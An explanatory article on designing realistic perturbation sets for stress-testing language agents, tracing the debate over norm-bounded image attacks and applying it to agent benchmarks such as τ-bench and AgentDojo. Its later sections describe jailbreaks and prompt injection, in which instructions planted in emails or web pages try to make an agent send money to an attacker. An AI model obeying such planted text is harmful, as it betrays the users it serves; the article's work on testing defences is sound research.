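# Choosing realistic perturbations when stress testing language agents

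## What does it mean to perturb a language agent in a test?

A language agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, calling tools and reading their results. The tools may search a database, run code or send a message. Developers have built such agents for software engineering, customer service and web browsing. They usually judge an agent by its clean score, the share of a fixed set of tasks it completes when every request is clear and every tool works.

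In real use, customers mistype, servers stall and documents go out of date. To stress test an agent for such problems, testers deliberately change what it reads or how its environment behaves, then run the same task again. Each change is called a perturbation. Test designers have to decide which perturbations are realistic enough to include. This choice strongly affects the score, because an agent may handle some perturbations well and others badly.

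### How an agent works through a task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sequence for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program around the model first assembles a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the working environment and the user's message. If the model responds by requesting a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds with a message for the user instead.

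Suppose an airline runs such an agent for customer service. A customer asks it to cancel Friday's flight and refund the original card. The agent looks up the booking and finds a business-class ticket with no part of the trip flown. It reads the airline's policy, which lets business passengers cancel. It asks the customer to confirm and then cancels the booking, and the money goes back to the card.

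*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes airline tasks of this kind, with a second language model playing the customer. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the benchmark, includes the full policy. The agent may cancel a ticket if the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason. The cancellation tool doesn't check these conditions, so an agent that misreads the policy can cancel a ticket it should have left alone without triggering an error message.

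Whatever enters the prompt tends to stay there. In Codex, as Bolin explains, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, until the conversation grows too long and the program replaces it with a shorter version. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, express the same thing formally. They treat tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step t the agent chooses an action a_t on the basis of the history

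h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, o_t),

where each o is something the agent has observed and each a is something it has done. If a tester alters o_1, the alteration is still in the history at step 20. The agent may also have acted differently because of it, in which case the later observations differ as well. A program that labels a single photograph has one input and gives one answer, so a tester need only say what changed. For an agent the tester must also say when.

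### Where a change can enter

A channel is a route by which information reaches the agent. The airline example has at least three: the customer's message, tool results, and stored context such as policy documents and earlier conversation.

A test can change only the wording of the customer's message, for example to "need to cancel fridays flight pls, refund to same card". In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had a language model write five versions of each task in roughly this style, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. They told the model to keep all of the original information in every version.

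A perturbation on the tool channel might make the booking lookup time out. Zhou and colleagues intercept the agent's first tool call and return a message that the tool timed out. They always use the first call so that the error occurs at the same point in the task for every model. If the agent then repeats the call correctly, it gets full credit.

The third channel is stored context, where the agent might find an outdated policy document, such as one that calls for refunds as travel certificates when the current rules send them to the original card. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentPerturb* of a costlier error: an old document could lead a customer-service agent to approve a refund that the current rules prohibit. Unlike a timeout, an old document gives no sign that anything has gone wrong.

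Researchers divide the channels differently. Xu and colleagues use four: the user's utterance, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, and the tool contract, meaning the names, argument formats and returned fields of the tools. They remove information, add irrelevant information or insert an error in each channel, which gives twelve families of change. Zhou and colleagues sort 22 types of change by the part of their formal model that each one affects. They put a misleading tool description under "reward", because the agent uses descriptions to choose between similar tools, whereas in the first scheme it belongs to the tool contract. Only the second scheme has a separate place for timeouts. To interpret a finding that an agent is "weak on tools", readers therefore need to know which scheme the test used.

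### What makes a change a fair test

The perturbation set is all the changes that a test allows for a given task. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) defines it formally as a map U that assigns to each input x a set U(x) of permitted variants. The paper also proves that a list of editing rules, applied to every input, can describe exactly the same sets. A tester may therefore write out the variants of the airline task by hand, or write a rule such as "the first tool call times out" and apply it to every task. For an agent, x has to include the request, the documents, the tools and the way the tools respond.

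A perturbation is valid if the agent can still solve the task and the correct outcome is still known. Xu and colleagues use a separate language model to check that each proposed change alters only one channel, preserves the goal, leaves at least one way to succeed and produces a task that runs. They allow a change to remove necessary information if the agent can recover it by asking. For example, if the customer's message no longer mentions Friday, the agent should ask which flight to cancel, and the simulated customer can answer.

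The outdated policy is a valid test of an agent's care only if the agent can discover that the policy is outdated. A careful agent can find the right rule if it also has access to the current policy and both documents are dated. But if the old document is the only one available, has no date, and contradicts nothing else the agent can see, the agent can't discover the mistake, so failing the test doesn't show whether it is careful.

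The oracle is the rule or check that decides whether the outcome is correct. Yao and colleagues compare the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and check that the agent told the customer what the task required. This oracle suits perturbation well, because a reworded request should leave the database in the same state as the original. But they acknowledge that an agent can pass after skipping the customer's confirmation, which the policy requires. An oracle can also wrongly fail an agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the policy and reached a better result for the customer, but the oracle marked it as a failure.

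Even the unaltered tasks may be faulty. Cuadron and colleagues found errors such as wrong answers and ambiguous specifications in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. A tester who perturbs a faulty task may well blame the perturbation for failures that the original fault caused.

### Attacks and accidents

Someone may have planted an outdated policy on purpose, or an employee may have forgotten to delete it. The text that reaches the agent can be identical in both cases, so a test should state how it assumes the text got there.

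For attacks, the statement is a threat model, which specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on a threat model even when security is not the motive, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or immediately refuted. In the airline case, the attacker might want the refund on a different card, know which documents the agent reads, and be able to add text to one of them but not change the booking database.

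For accidents, the corresponding statement is a fault model, which specifies what failures occur, how often and in what pattern. Rabanser and colleagues, who exclude attacks from their study, give a complete one. Each tool call has a 20% chance of triggering a fault. Of those faults, 30% are timeouts, 25% are server errors, 20% are refusals for too many requests and 15% are network failures. The remaining 10% are incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

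The pattern of faults matters as much as their rate. In the published pseudocode, the code around the tool makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees any error, with chances of success of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105, so although the headline fault rate is 20%, only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.105) end in a failure that the agent has to handle. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) makes the pattern explicit by separating permanent, transient and intermittent faults. An agent should retry a lookup that fails once, but it needs another plan if the lookup never recovers.

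### Two ways to score the same set

Suppose a tester allows five variants of the airline task, all valid, and the agent passes four.

| Variant | Channel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The request has typos and abbreviations | Customer's message | Pass |
| The first booking lookup times out | Tool result | Pass |
| The booking record uses different field names | Tool result | Pass |
| The history includes an unrelated question about baggage | Stored context | Pass |
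| An outdated policy sits beside the current one | Stored context | Fail |

Let s(v) be 1 if the oracle accepts the outcome on variant v and 0 if it does not, and let p(v) be the probability of drawing v from a stated distribution. Average-case robustness is the expected success:

A(x) = Σ p(v) · s(v), summed over all v in U(x).

Worst-case robustness is success under the most damaging variant:

W(x) = min s(v), over the same v in U(x).

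If the five variants are equally likely, A(x) = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 5 = 0.8, while W(x) = 0 for the same agent and the same set. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) states that, for classifiers, the worst case shows only whether the average is below 1, not how far below.

The average depends on the probabilities as well as on the set. If the outdated policy turned up in one conversation in a hundred, A(x) would rise to 0.99, but W(x) would stay at 0. Which figure to report depends on the purpose of the test. The worst case is also harder to measure. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Measuring the worst case requires a search for the most damaging variant, and in a large set no one can be sure of having found it.

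An agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, even when the task hasn't changed. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, it completed about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task on all eight attempts was only about 25%. One failure on the outdated-policy variant is therefore weak evidence that the policy caused it. It is better to run the original and each variant several times and use s(v) for the success rate. The worst case still needs care, because the lowest of several rates, each estimated from a few runs, tends to fall below the true worst-case rate.

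### Too narrow or too wide

Both scores are only as informative as the set of variants used to compute them. If the five variants differed from the original request by no more than a comma, an agent could correctly score 1 on both measures and still fail at the first timeout.

The set can also be too wide. The tester could delete the booking from the database, make every lookup fail forever, or replace "cancel" with "rebook" while still expecting a cancellation. No agent should pass these variants. Adding one of them to the five above lowers the average from 0.8 to 4/6, or about 0.67, for a reason unrelated to the agent. The worst case becomes 0 for every agent, so it no longer distinguishes good agents from bad ones. A tester could keep the permanently failed lookup by rewriting the oracle to accept a transfer to a human, but the test would then measure whether the agent knows when to stop.

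Carlini and colleagues argue on similar grounds for limiting the attacker, because an unconstrained attacker could corrupt the model itself or alter a picture until it showed something else. Changes that make a task impossible are fairly easy to notice. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than the agent incapable. That check doesn't help with a change that good agents handle half the time, such as an ambiguous date in a policy document, so people have to argue about whether the agent or the test is at fault.

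Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem first. They usually used a norm bound, a numerical limit on how much a perturbed input may differ from the original, such as a maximum change per pixel.

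## Why were image perturbations bounded by a norm, and what was wrong with that?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Many researchers then tried to build classifiers that resist such changes, and most of them tested their defences in the same way. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) called this procedure the "standard rules" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They inferred it from well over fifty papers, many of which did not state it clearly.

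### The standard rules

The tester draws an image x, with true label y, from the same data used to develop the classifier. An attacker may then add a change δ, provided that its norm is no more than a fixed limit ε. The norm is a single number for the size of the change. If δ_i is the change to the i-th colour value in the image, the p-norm is

‖δ‖_p = (Σ |δ_i|^p)^(1/p).

Three norms are common. The 2-norm is straight-line distance, the ∞-norm is the largest change to any single value, and the 0-norm is the number of values that change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 in the ∞-norm lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8. Researchers call the set of all images within the limit a norm ball.

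Within the ball, the attacker searches for the change that most increases the classifier's loss L, a number that grows as the output moves away from the right label:

δ_adv = argmax L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε.

The score is the share of images that the classifier f then gets wrong:

E[1(f(x + δ_adv) ≠ y)],

where 1(…) equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and E is the average over images. Subtracting this error rate from 1 gives the worst-case robustness W(x), averaged over the images, as long as the search really finds the most damaging change.

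The rules had several advantages. If every permitted change is too small to alter what the picture shows, the original label still applies, and nobody has to check the altered image. The rules also made claims easy to refute and compare. If a developer claims 50% accuracy at a limit of 8/255 on a public set of images, anyone can search for damaging changes within that limit. A deliberate search can also find rare failures that random trials miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault.

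Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy proposed measuring errors inside a norm ball as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones. But according to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, the best defences were trained directly against norm-bounded changes and seemed not to help against other kinds.

By then, researchers often used the norm out of habit. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms. Half of the 27 used them because other papers had. A fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no justification.

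### What real attackers can do

Gilmer and colleagues asked what an attacker could submit to a working system. They described five action spaces, or sets of inputs available to the attacker, and looked for a real example of each.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
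| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past both cameras and guards |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam or working malware |
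| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | An attempt to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the attack to succeed, so they put up with odd cropping or a wide border. Spammers often compose a picture from scratch to get an advertisement past the filter, so a limit on the distance from an original image is meaningless.

The group searched for a product, service or system that an attacker would have reason to attack with indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling case. Attackers may well prefer a subtle change, because it can go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. But if the subtle one fails, they can try an obvious change.

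Papers on defences often gave the example of an attacker who makes tiny alterations to a stop sign so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Knocking it down requires no knowledge of machine learning and works every time, in any light and from any angle. Wind also blows signs over, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists invisible changes better if it reads ordinary signs less accurately.

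They also tested a more realistic attacker on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The best defence at the time had survived many attempts to break it within its norm limit. When the attacker could repaint the background but had to leave the digit clearly legible, the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, typically within six tries.

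An attacker may not need to change the image. In what the group calls the test set attack, someone submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences increase the error rate on ordinary images, which makes this attack easier. In a separate passage of the same paper, Goodfellow argues instead that the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them.

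### A poor measure of what people see

Even if an attacker needed the change to be invisible, the norm would be a poor measure of visibility. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people barely notice when an image shifts sideways by one pixel, but for most images the shift is large in any norm. For example, shifting a row of six pixels with the values 0, 0, 0, 255, 255, 255 one place to the right gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 255, 255. The fourth pixel changes by 255 steps, about 32 times the usual limit of 8.

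Sen and colleagues directly tested whether the norms match human perception. They recruited 68 people online and kept the results of the 42 who passed the attention checks. Each participant increased a change to a photograph in steps until they could just notice it.

One of their comparisons applies to every *p* above 0. In a photograph of a cat, they altered either 288 red values scattered at random or 288 red values around the eyes. When *s* values each move by *a* steps, the norm is *a* · *s*^(1/*p*). Both changes have the same *s*, so if any of these norms matched perception, people would notice both at the same *a*. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 steps and the change around the eyes at 37. The study used only three photographs, but that is enough to refute a rule meant to hold for every image.

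### Scores that did not hold up

The standard rules define the score precisely, but computing it requires finding the most damaging change in a norm ball. This is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Testers therefore use approximate searches, and when a search misses the most damaging change, the classifier looks more robust than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 defences that Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye showed in three papers to be weaker than first reported.

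One sign of a faulty test is hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. An attacker who can inspect the classifier's internal workings can do everything an outsider can, so should succeed at least as often. An attacker who will accept any wrong label should also succeed at least as often as one who needs a particular wrong label. If either result is reversed, the search for successful attacks was probably inadequate. This check catches only some faulty tests, because the search can fail for every kind of attacker at once.

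These corrections also count in favour of the standard rules. The critics could refute the original scores because everyone agreed on which changes were allowed.

### When the right label changes inside the ball

The standard rules assume that no change within the limit alters the true label. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) showed in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that this assumption can fail. A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the picture still shows the same thing, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the picture now shows something else. The standard rules penalise only excessive sensitivity.

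A classifier that returns the same label for every image is perfectly stable, because no perturbation can change its answer, but it is useless. Jacobsen and colleagues give a more practical example, a classifier that first turns every grey pixel black or white. This step erases most small changes in brightness, so the classifier does well under the ∞-norm. But it can also make two images identical even though people clearly read one as a 1 and the other as a 4.

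Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues extended the experiments in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They set a limit of 0.4 in the ∞-norm, meaning that no pixel's brightness could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program found the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. By that standard, the program changed the labels of 37% of its images, and the alterations made by hand changed 88%.

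The team gave the images to a classifier with a certificate, a mathematical proof that it would label at least 87% of the test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The classifier kept its original answers, as the proof guaranteed, but for most of these images those answers were now wrong. Among images whose label had changed at this limit, an undefended classifier agreed with people 51% of the time, while five defended ones agreed with them between 8% and 27% of the time.

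Choosing a smaller limit ε does not fully solve the problem. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If ε is larger than ε*(x), a classifier can pass the test only by mislabelling some images. If ε is smaller, the ball may leave out harmless changes with a large norm, such as the one-pixel shift, on which the classifier may still fail.

To avoid both faults, a tester would need a distance that places every image with the same label as x closer to x than any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Anyone who had it could label every new image correctly by keeping one labelled example of each digit and using the label of the nearest example.

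A clear weakness of the experiments is that a limit of 0.4 is nearly 13 times as large as 8/255, and handwritten digits are simple enough to redraw within it. For colour photographs, the smallest label-changing perturbation the team cites has an ∞-norm of 16/255, and it made a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain. But the team also found that even digit classifiers trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 were more prone to excessive invariance than undefended ones.

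### How far the norm ball can be defended

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote both papers on excessive invariance and is also the first author of a well-known defence of norm-bounded testing. Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded attacker is "highly limited" and differs from real ones. But they require any threat model to be precise enough to test, and a norm limit meets that requirement. They also argue that fooling a classifier with a change outside the stated limit reveals something useful about the classifier but does not refute its developer's claim.

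Carlini and colleagues also argue that resisting norm-bounded changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for resisting a realistic attacker. A classifier that fails under tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against such an attacker, who can do more. This argument is sound if the attacker can make every change within the bound and none of those changes alters the right answer. It fails for the digits at a bound of 0.4, where a classifier that agreed with people would have to fail the test. It is also weaker where attackers cannot adjust inputs freely, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge happens in malware detection and language modelling.

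The two camps partly agree, and Goodfellow belongs to both. Gilmer and colleagues object to using norm-bounded scores as evidence of security, but they accept research on small perturbations if its stated purpose is to understand and improve classifiers. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, goes further and calls the bounded setting "somewhat contrived". He would measure accuracy at all perturbation strengths, from invisible to severe, because a single small limit rewards progress only on invisible changes.

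The dispute returned with language models in 2025 and 2026. For images, researchers had meanwhile tried several ways of replacing the norm ball.

### Measuring distance as people see it

One option is to keep a numerical limit but measure distance differently. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a neural network for this. They pass both images through the network, collect and rescale the values that it computes at each layer, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists of values:

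d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂,

where φ(x) is the list for image x. To check this against human judgement, they showed people pairs of images for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The test covered seven types of attack at three strengths. The average distance for each attack closely tracked how often people answered "different", with a correlation of 0.94.

Training against changes within this distance also made a classifier more robust to attacks not used in its training. On photographs of 100 kinds of object, the resulting classifier withstood all five of the other attacks on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% for the best classifier trained against a single one of those attacks. Its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 72.6% compared with 89.1% for ordinary training.

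Studies of such distances disagree. Sen and colleagues found that neither neural-network distances nor structural similarity, an older measure of image quality, matched their participants' judgements. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019), also based on human ratings, recommends replacing norms with image-quality measures. The results may be compatible, because a distance can rank attacks correctly on average while misjudging particular images. Laidlaw and colleagues averaged over many pairs of images, whereas Sen and colleagues examined particular ones.

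A neural network may also be unreliable for evaluating other neural networks because it may share their weaknesses, a problem Gilmer and colleagues had already raised in 2018. Limiting perturbations by a better measure of visibility still excludes visible changes that don't change the right answer, such as a sticker on part of a sign.

### Listing or learning the changes

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich proposed a list of common corruptions that involve no attacker, such as blur, fog and pixelation. Fog is easy to defend as realistic, and a tester can report the average score without searching for the worst case. *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) applied 12 of the corruptions at their highest severity, and an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 95.2% on clean images to 67.0%.

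Developers can train on a published list of corruptions, which weakens it as a test. When Wong and Kolter did so, accuracy rose to 87.7% on the 12 corruptions and 85.0% on three others that they had kept out of training. However, the three came from the same families (blur, weather and digital effects) as the 12. Borji warns that networks trained on one kind of noise can still fail on a similar kind. Gilmer and colleagues had recommended the stricter check of keeping whole families of changes out of training.

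Wong and Kolter's main proposal was to learn the perturbation set from examples. They begin with pairs of images, such as the same room under two different lights. A program called a generator, g, learns to produce the second image from the first image x and a short list of numbers z. The set then contains everything that the generator can produce from a small z:

S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }.

This uses a norm again, but to limit the generator's input instead of the pixels. The data can also guide the choice of ε. For the corruptions, Wong and Kolter used values that covered 25%, 50% and 75% of the encoded examples.

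They propose two checks on a learned set. It should contain a close match for each real change, and it should give real changes a high probability. The first check catches a set that is too narrow, but the set of all possible images would pass it. The second penalizes a set that is spread too widely. Neither check confirms that a generated image still has its original label.

Testing only on the learned set can also hide a loss of accuracy on real photographs, as their lighting experiment shows. They trained models to identify the materials in about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. Compared with training on the photographs alone, training against the worst lighting in the learned set raised accuracy under the worst generated lighting from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy on real photographs under varied lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

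### Removing the limit

Researchers can also drop the limit and have people decide what each image shows. The task in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018) is to say whether a picture unambiguously shows a bird or a bicycle. Several people label each picture, and the dataset includes it only if they all agree. Their labels replace the assumption that small changes preserve the right answer, so a test can include large changes and pictures that weren't made by altering another picture.

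This approach loses much of the norm ball's convenience. Human labels take time and money, and the unanimity rule excludes ambiguous pictures that a deployed classifier might receive. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) adds that the strength of attacks is hard to compare fairly without a common limit, and that it is unclear what a provable defence would mean.

### Constraints instead of a distance

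*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) starts with malware. A malware detector typically converts a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests. An attacker may be able to calculate a change to the list that would fool the detector, but there may be no working program with exactly the resulting features. For example, adding a single system call can require new parameters and imports, which change other features.

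Pierazzi and colleagues therefore define the allowed changes on the programs themselves, in what they call the problem space. They set four constraints and use them to compare attacks in several fields, including norm-bounded attacks on images.

| Constraint | For a program | For an image under a norm bound |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | For example, the attacker may add code but not remove it | Pixel values must stay whole numbers from 0 to 255 |
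| Preserved semantics | The program still does what it did before | The norm limit |
| Plausibility | A person inspecting the program would take it for genuine | The norm limit |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives routine clean-up, such as the removal of unused code | None considered |

Formally, a changed program T(z) must give the same results as the original z on every test in a chosen suite, and it must pass every plausibility check. Each expected clean-up step A must also leave it unchanged, so that A(T(z)) = T(z).

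The norm caused so much confusion partly because researchers used one number both to preserve an image's meaning and to make it look genuine, although a change can do either without the other. With separate constraints, a tester can say why a change is unacceptable. These constraints also apply to inputs such as text, where pixel distances make no sense. Pierazzi and colleagues describe a text attack that swaps in similar characters or words to preserve the meaning. Its designers checked plausibility separately, using edit distance and a study with human readers.

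Applying the constraints still requires considerable judgement. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the tester relies on a suite of tests, which may miss a difference. A person often has to check whether a change is plausible. The constraints also only separate acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. They give no measure of how strong a change is or how often it occurs, so two testers can both satisfy them and still choose changes of very different difficulty.

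## Which lessons from image attacks carry over to agents?

The number of characters that differ between two requests to an agent is a poor measure of whether the requests mean the same thing. "Cancel Friday's flight" and "Cancel Sunday's flight" differ by only three letters but refer to different flights. Translating the Friday request into Spanish changes many more letters without changing its meaning.

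Some of the people who exposed the faults in norm-bounded testing, including Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have since turned to language models. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Carlini and Tramèr co-wrote, argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers, and that another decade of work may produce little progress.

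### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Much of their argument concerns jailbreaks, which are texts that get a language model to produce content its developer has prohibited. A jailbreak's success is harder to judge than a classifier's error, because a label can be checked against the correct one, while "harmful" output has no formal definition. Researchers have also dropped the limits on the attacker. They almost always let the attacker write anything, because any text might draw out a prohibited answer, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. Retraining would be a trivial attack on an image classifier, since the attacker could simply make it inaccurate.

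Finding the worst case is also harder with text. With an image, an attacker can calculate which way to shift every pixel to increase the classifier's loss. Text changes in whole words or word fragments, so the same calculation is a poor guide. Rando and colleagues report that people still found stronger jailbreaks by hand than programs did. That gap may be closing, as *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites automated attacks on agents that already outperform handwritten ones.

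Researchers usually evaluate the results by asking another language model whether each output is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Leo Schwinn and co-workers, compared the verdicts of four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and found that, on average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was difficult because it contained only outputs that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, but flagged outputs are the ones counted in an attack's reported success rate.

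Part of this problem doesn't arise with agents. If an airline's agent refunds the wrong card, the database shows the error, so testers don't need a judge. Rando and colleagues accept that an attacker's goal against an agent is often clear and that testers can measure success directly. They still object that realistic test environments are expensive to build and that the attacker may write anything. The hardest part of testing agents is therefore deciding which changes to allow.

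### Toy problems and real ones

Rando and colleagues also record the opposing view, that the work has become harder because researchers are finally attempting real security problems. Everyone knew that the norm ball was a simplification. Researchers could set similar limits for language models, such as a fixed number of words that the attacker may add before a request, but most have chosen to study realistic attackers instead. Gilmer and colleagues asked for much the same in 2018.

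In reply, Rando and colleagues ask researchers to state in each paper which of two aims they have. One is to show that a deployed system can cause clear and immediate harm, which is useful even without a precise definition of harm. The other is to advance scientific understanding, for which researchers should choose a narrow, formal problem, because only then can others measure progress and build on it. If researchers can't solve the narrow problems, Rando and colleagues see little hope for the broad ones.

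Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, also favour narrow problems. They blame the poor record of image defences on researchers who pursued better scores without a rigorous, standard evaluation. They want to split the safety of language models into parts that researchers can measure, reproduce and compare. Their attacker picks from a set C(x) of permitted changes to the input x, which plays the same role as U(x). They also describe attacks by how much the attacker knows and the resources an attack requires.

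They promised to assess after a year or more whether the field had changed. No such retrospective seems to have appeared by early December 2026. There are some signs of the change they wanted. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out a complete procedure, from the choice of attacks to grading and reporting, because differences in method can otherwise look like differences between models. But a single benchmark is weak evidence that the whole field has changed.

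The two camps have less to disagree about when the target is an agent, because an agent's deployment limits what attackers can do. For example, a stranger can write a hotel review that a travel-booking agent will read, but can't rewrite the booking database. Testers who adopt those limits can work on a problem that is both narrow and realistic.

### When a test needs a similarity bound

Image researchers needed a norm to limit how much an attack could change an image, because the right label depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer and the classifier hasn't been fooled. Rando and colleagues point out that a rule such as "never produce harmful content" applies to every input. The altered text therefore has no original meaning to preserve and doesn't have to stay close to any starting text.

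The same distinction applies to agents. Let f(x) be the outcome that the agent produces on input x, and let y(x) be the right one. To test whether the agent still completes its original task, the tester requires

f(x′) = y(x), for every x′ in U(x).

This is fair only if y(x′) = y(x), meaning that the change has left the right outcome alone. For a prohibition, let B be the set of forbidden outcomes. The tester then requires

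f(x′) ∉ B, for every x′ that the attacker could produce,

and x′ may look nothing like x.

Suppose a customer wants to cancel Friday's business-class flight and have the original card refunded. A tester can add typos to the message or rewrite it completely, as long as it still asks for that cancellation and that refund. But if the tester changes one field of the booking record from business to economy, and none of the policy's other conditions for cancelling is met, the agent should refuse. The tester must then discard this variant or change the expected outcome to a refusal. In both cases the tester has to work out what the changed task requires, because they can't tell this from the size of the edit.

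Now suppose the airline wants to know whether the agent ever reveals a stored card number to someone who shouldn't have it. The tester can replace the customer's message with a long story, a forged memo from the head office or a page of nonsense. If the agent reveals the number in response to any of these, it has failed, so limiting how far the message may depart from the original would only hide failures.

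Some rules fall between these two cases. For example, "Never cancel a ticket that the policy protects" depends on the booking and the policy, but not on how the customer asks. The tester can therefore vary the customer's message without limit, as long as the booking and the policy stay fixed.

| Requirement | What the right outcome depends on | What the tester may change freely |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Friday's flight and refund the original card | The request, the booking and the policy | Only what leaves the right outcome unchanged |
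| Never cancel a ticket that the policy protects | The booking and the policy | The customer's message |
| Never reveal a stored card number to an outsider | None of these | Anything an attacker could change |

A prohibition still needs a careful oracle. If a customer types a card number and asks the agent to repeat it, a program that searches for card numbers will report a leak, although the customer has learned nothing. Rando and colleagues likewise argue that a jailbreak reveals no new weakness if the model only repeats harmful text that the attacker supplied. The search can also miss a real leak, for example if the agent gives out four digits at a time. An agent that refuses every request will never leak anything, so the tester also has to check that the agent does its job.

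### Limiting where the attacker can write

The best-known security test for agents, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), limits which channel the attacker can use instead of how far the altered input can be from the original. It tests prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them. *AgentDojo* has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It includes 97 ordinary user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a separate list of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account.

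In each environment, the attacker may write anything in certain marked places but can't alter the user's request, the tools or the rest of the data. Debenedetti and colleagues chose places that an outsider could plausibly control and that the agent has to read to do its task. They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 attacker goals, or 144 pairs, and the four environments originally had 629 pairs in total. The version of the benchmark used for *SecOPD* (2026) has 949, with all of the added pairs in the office workspace.

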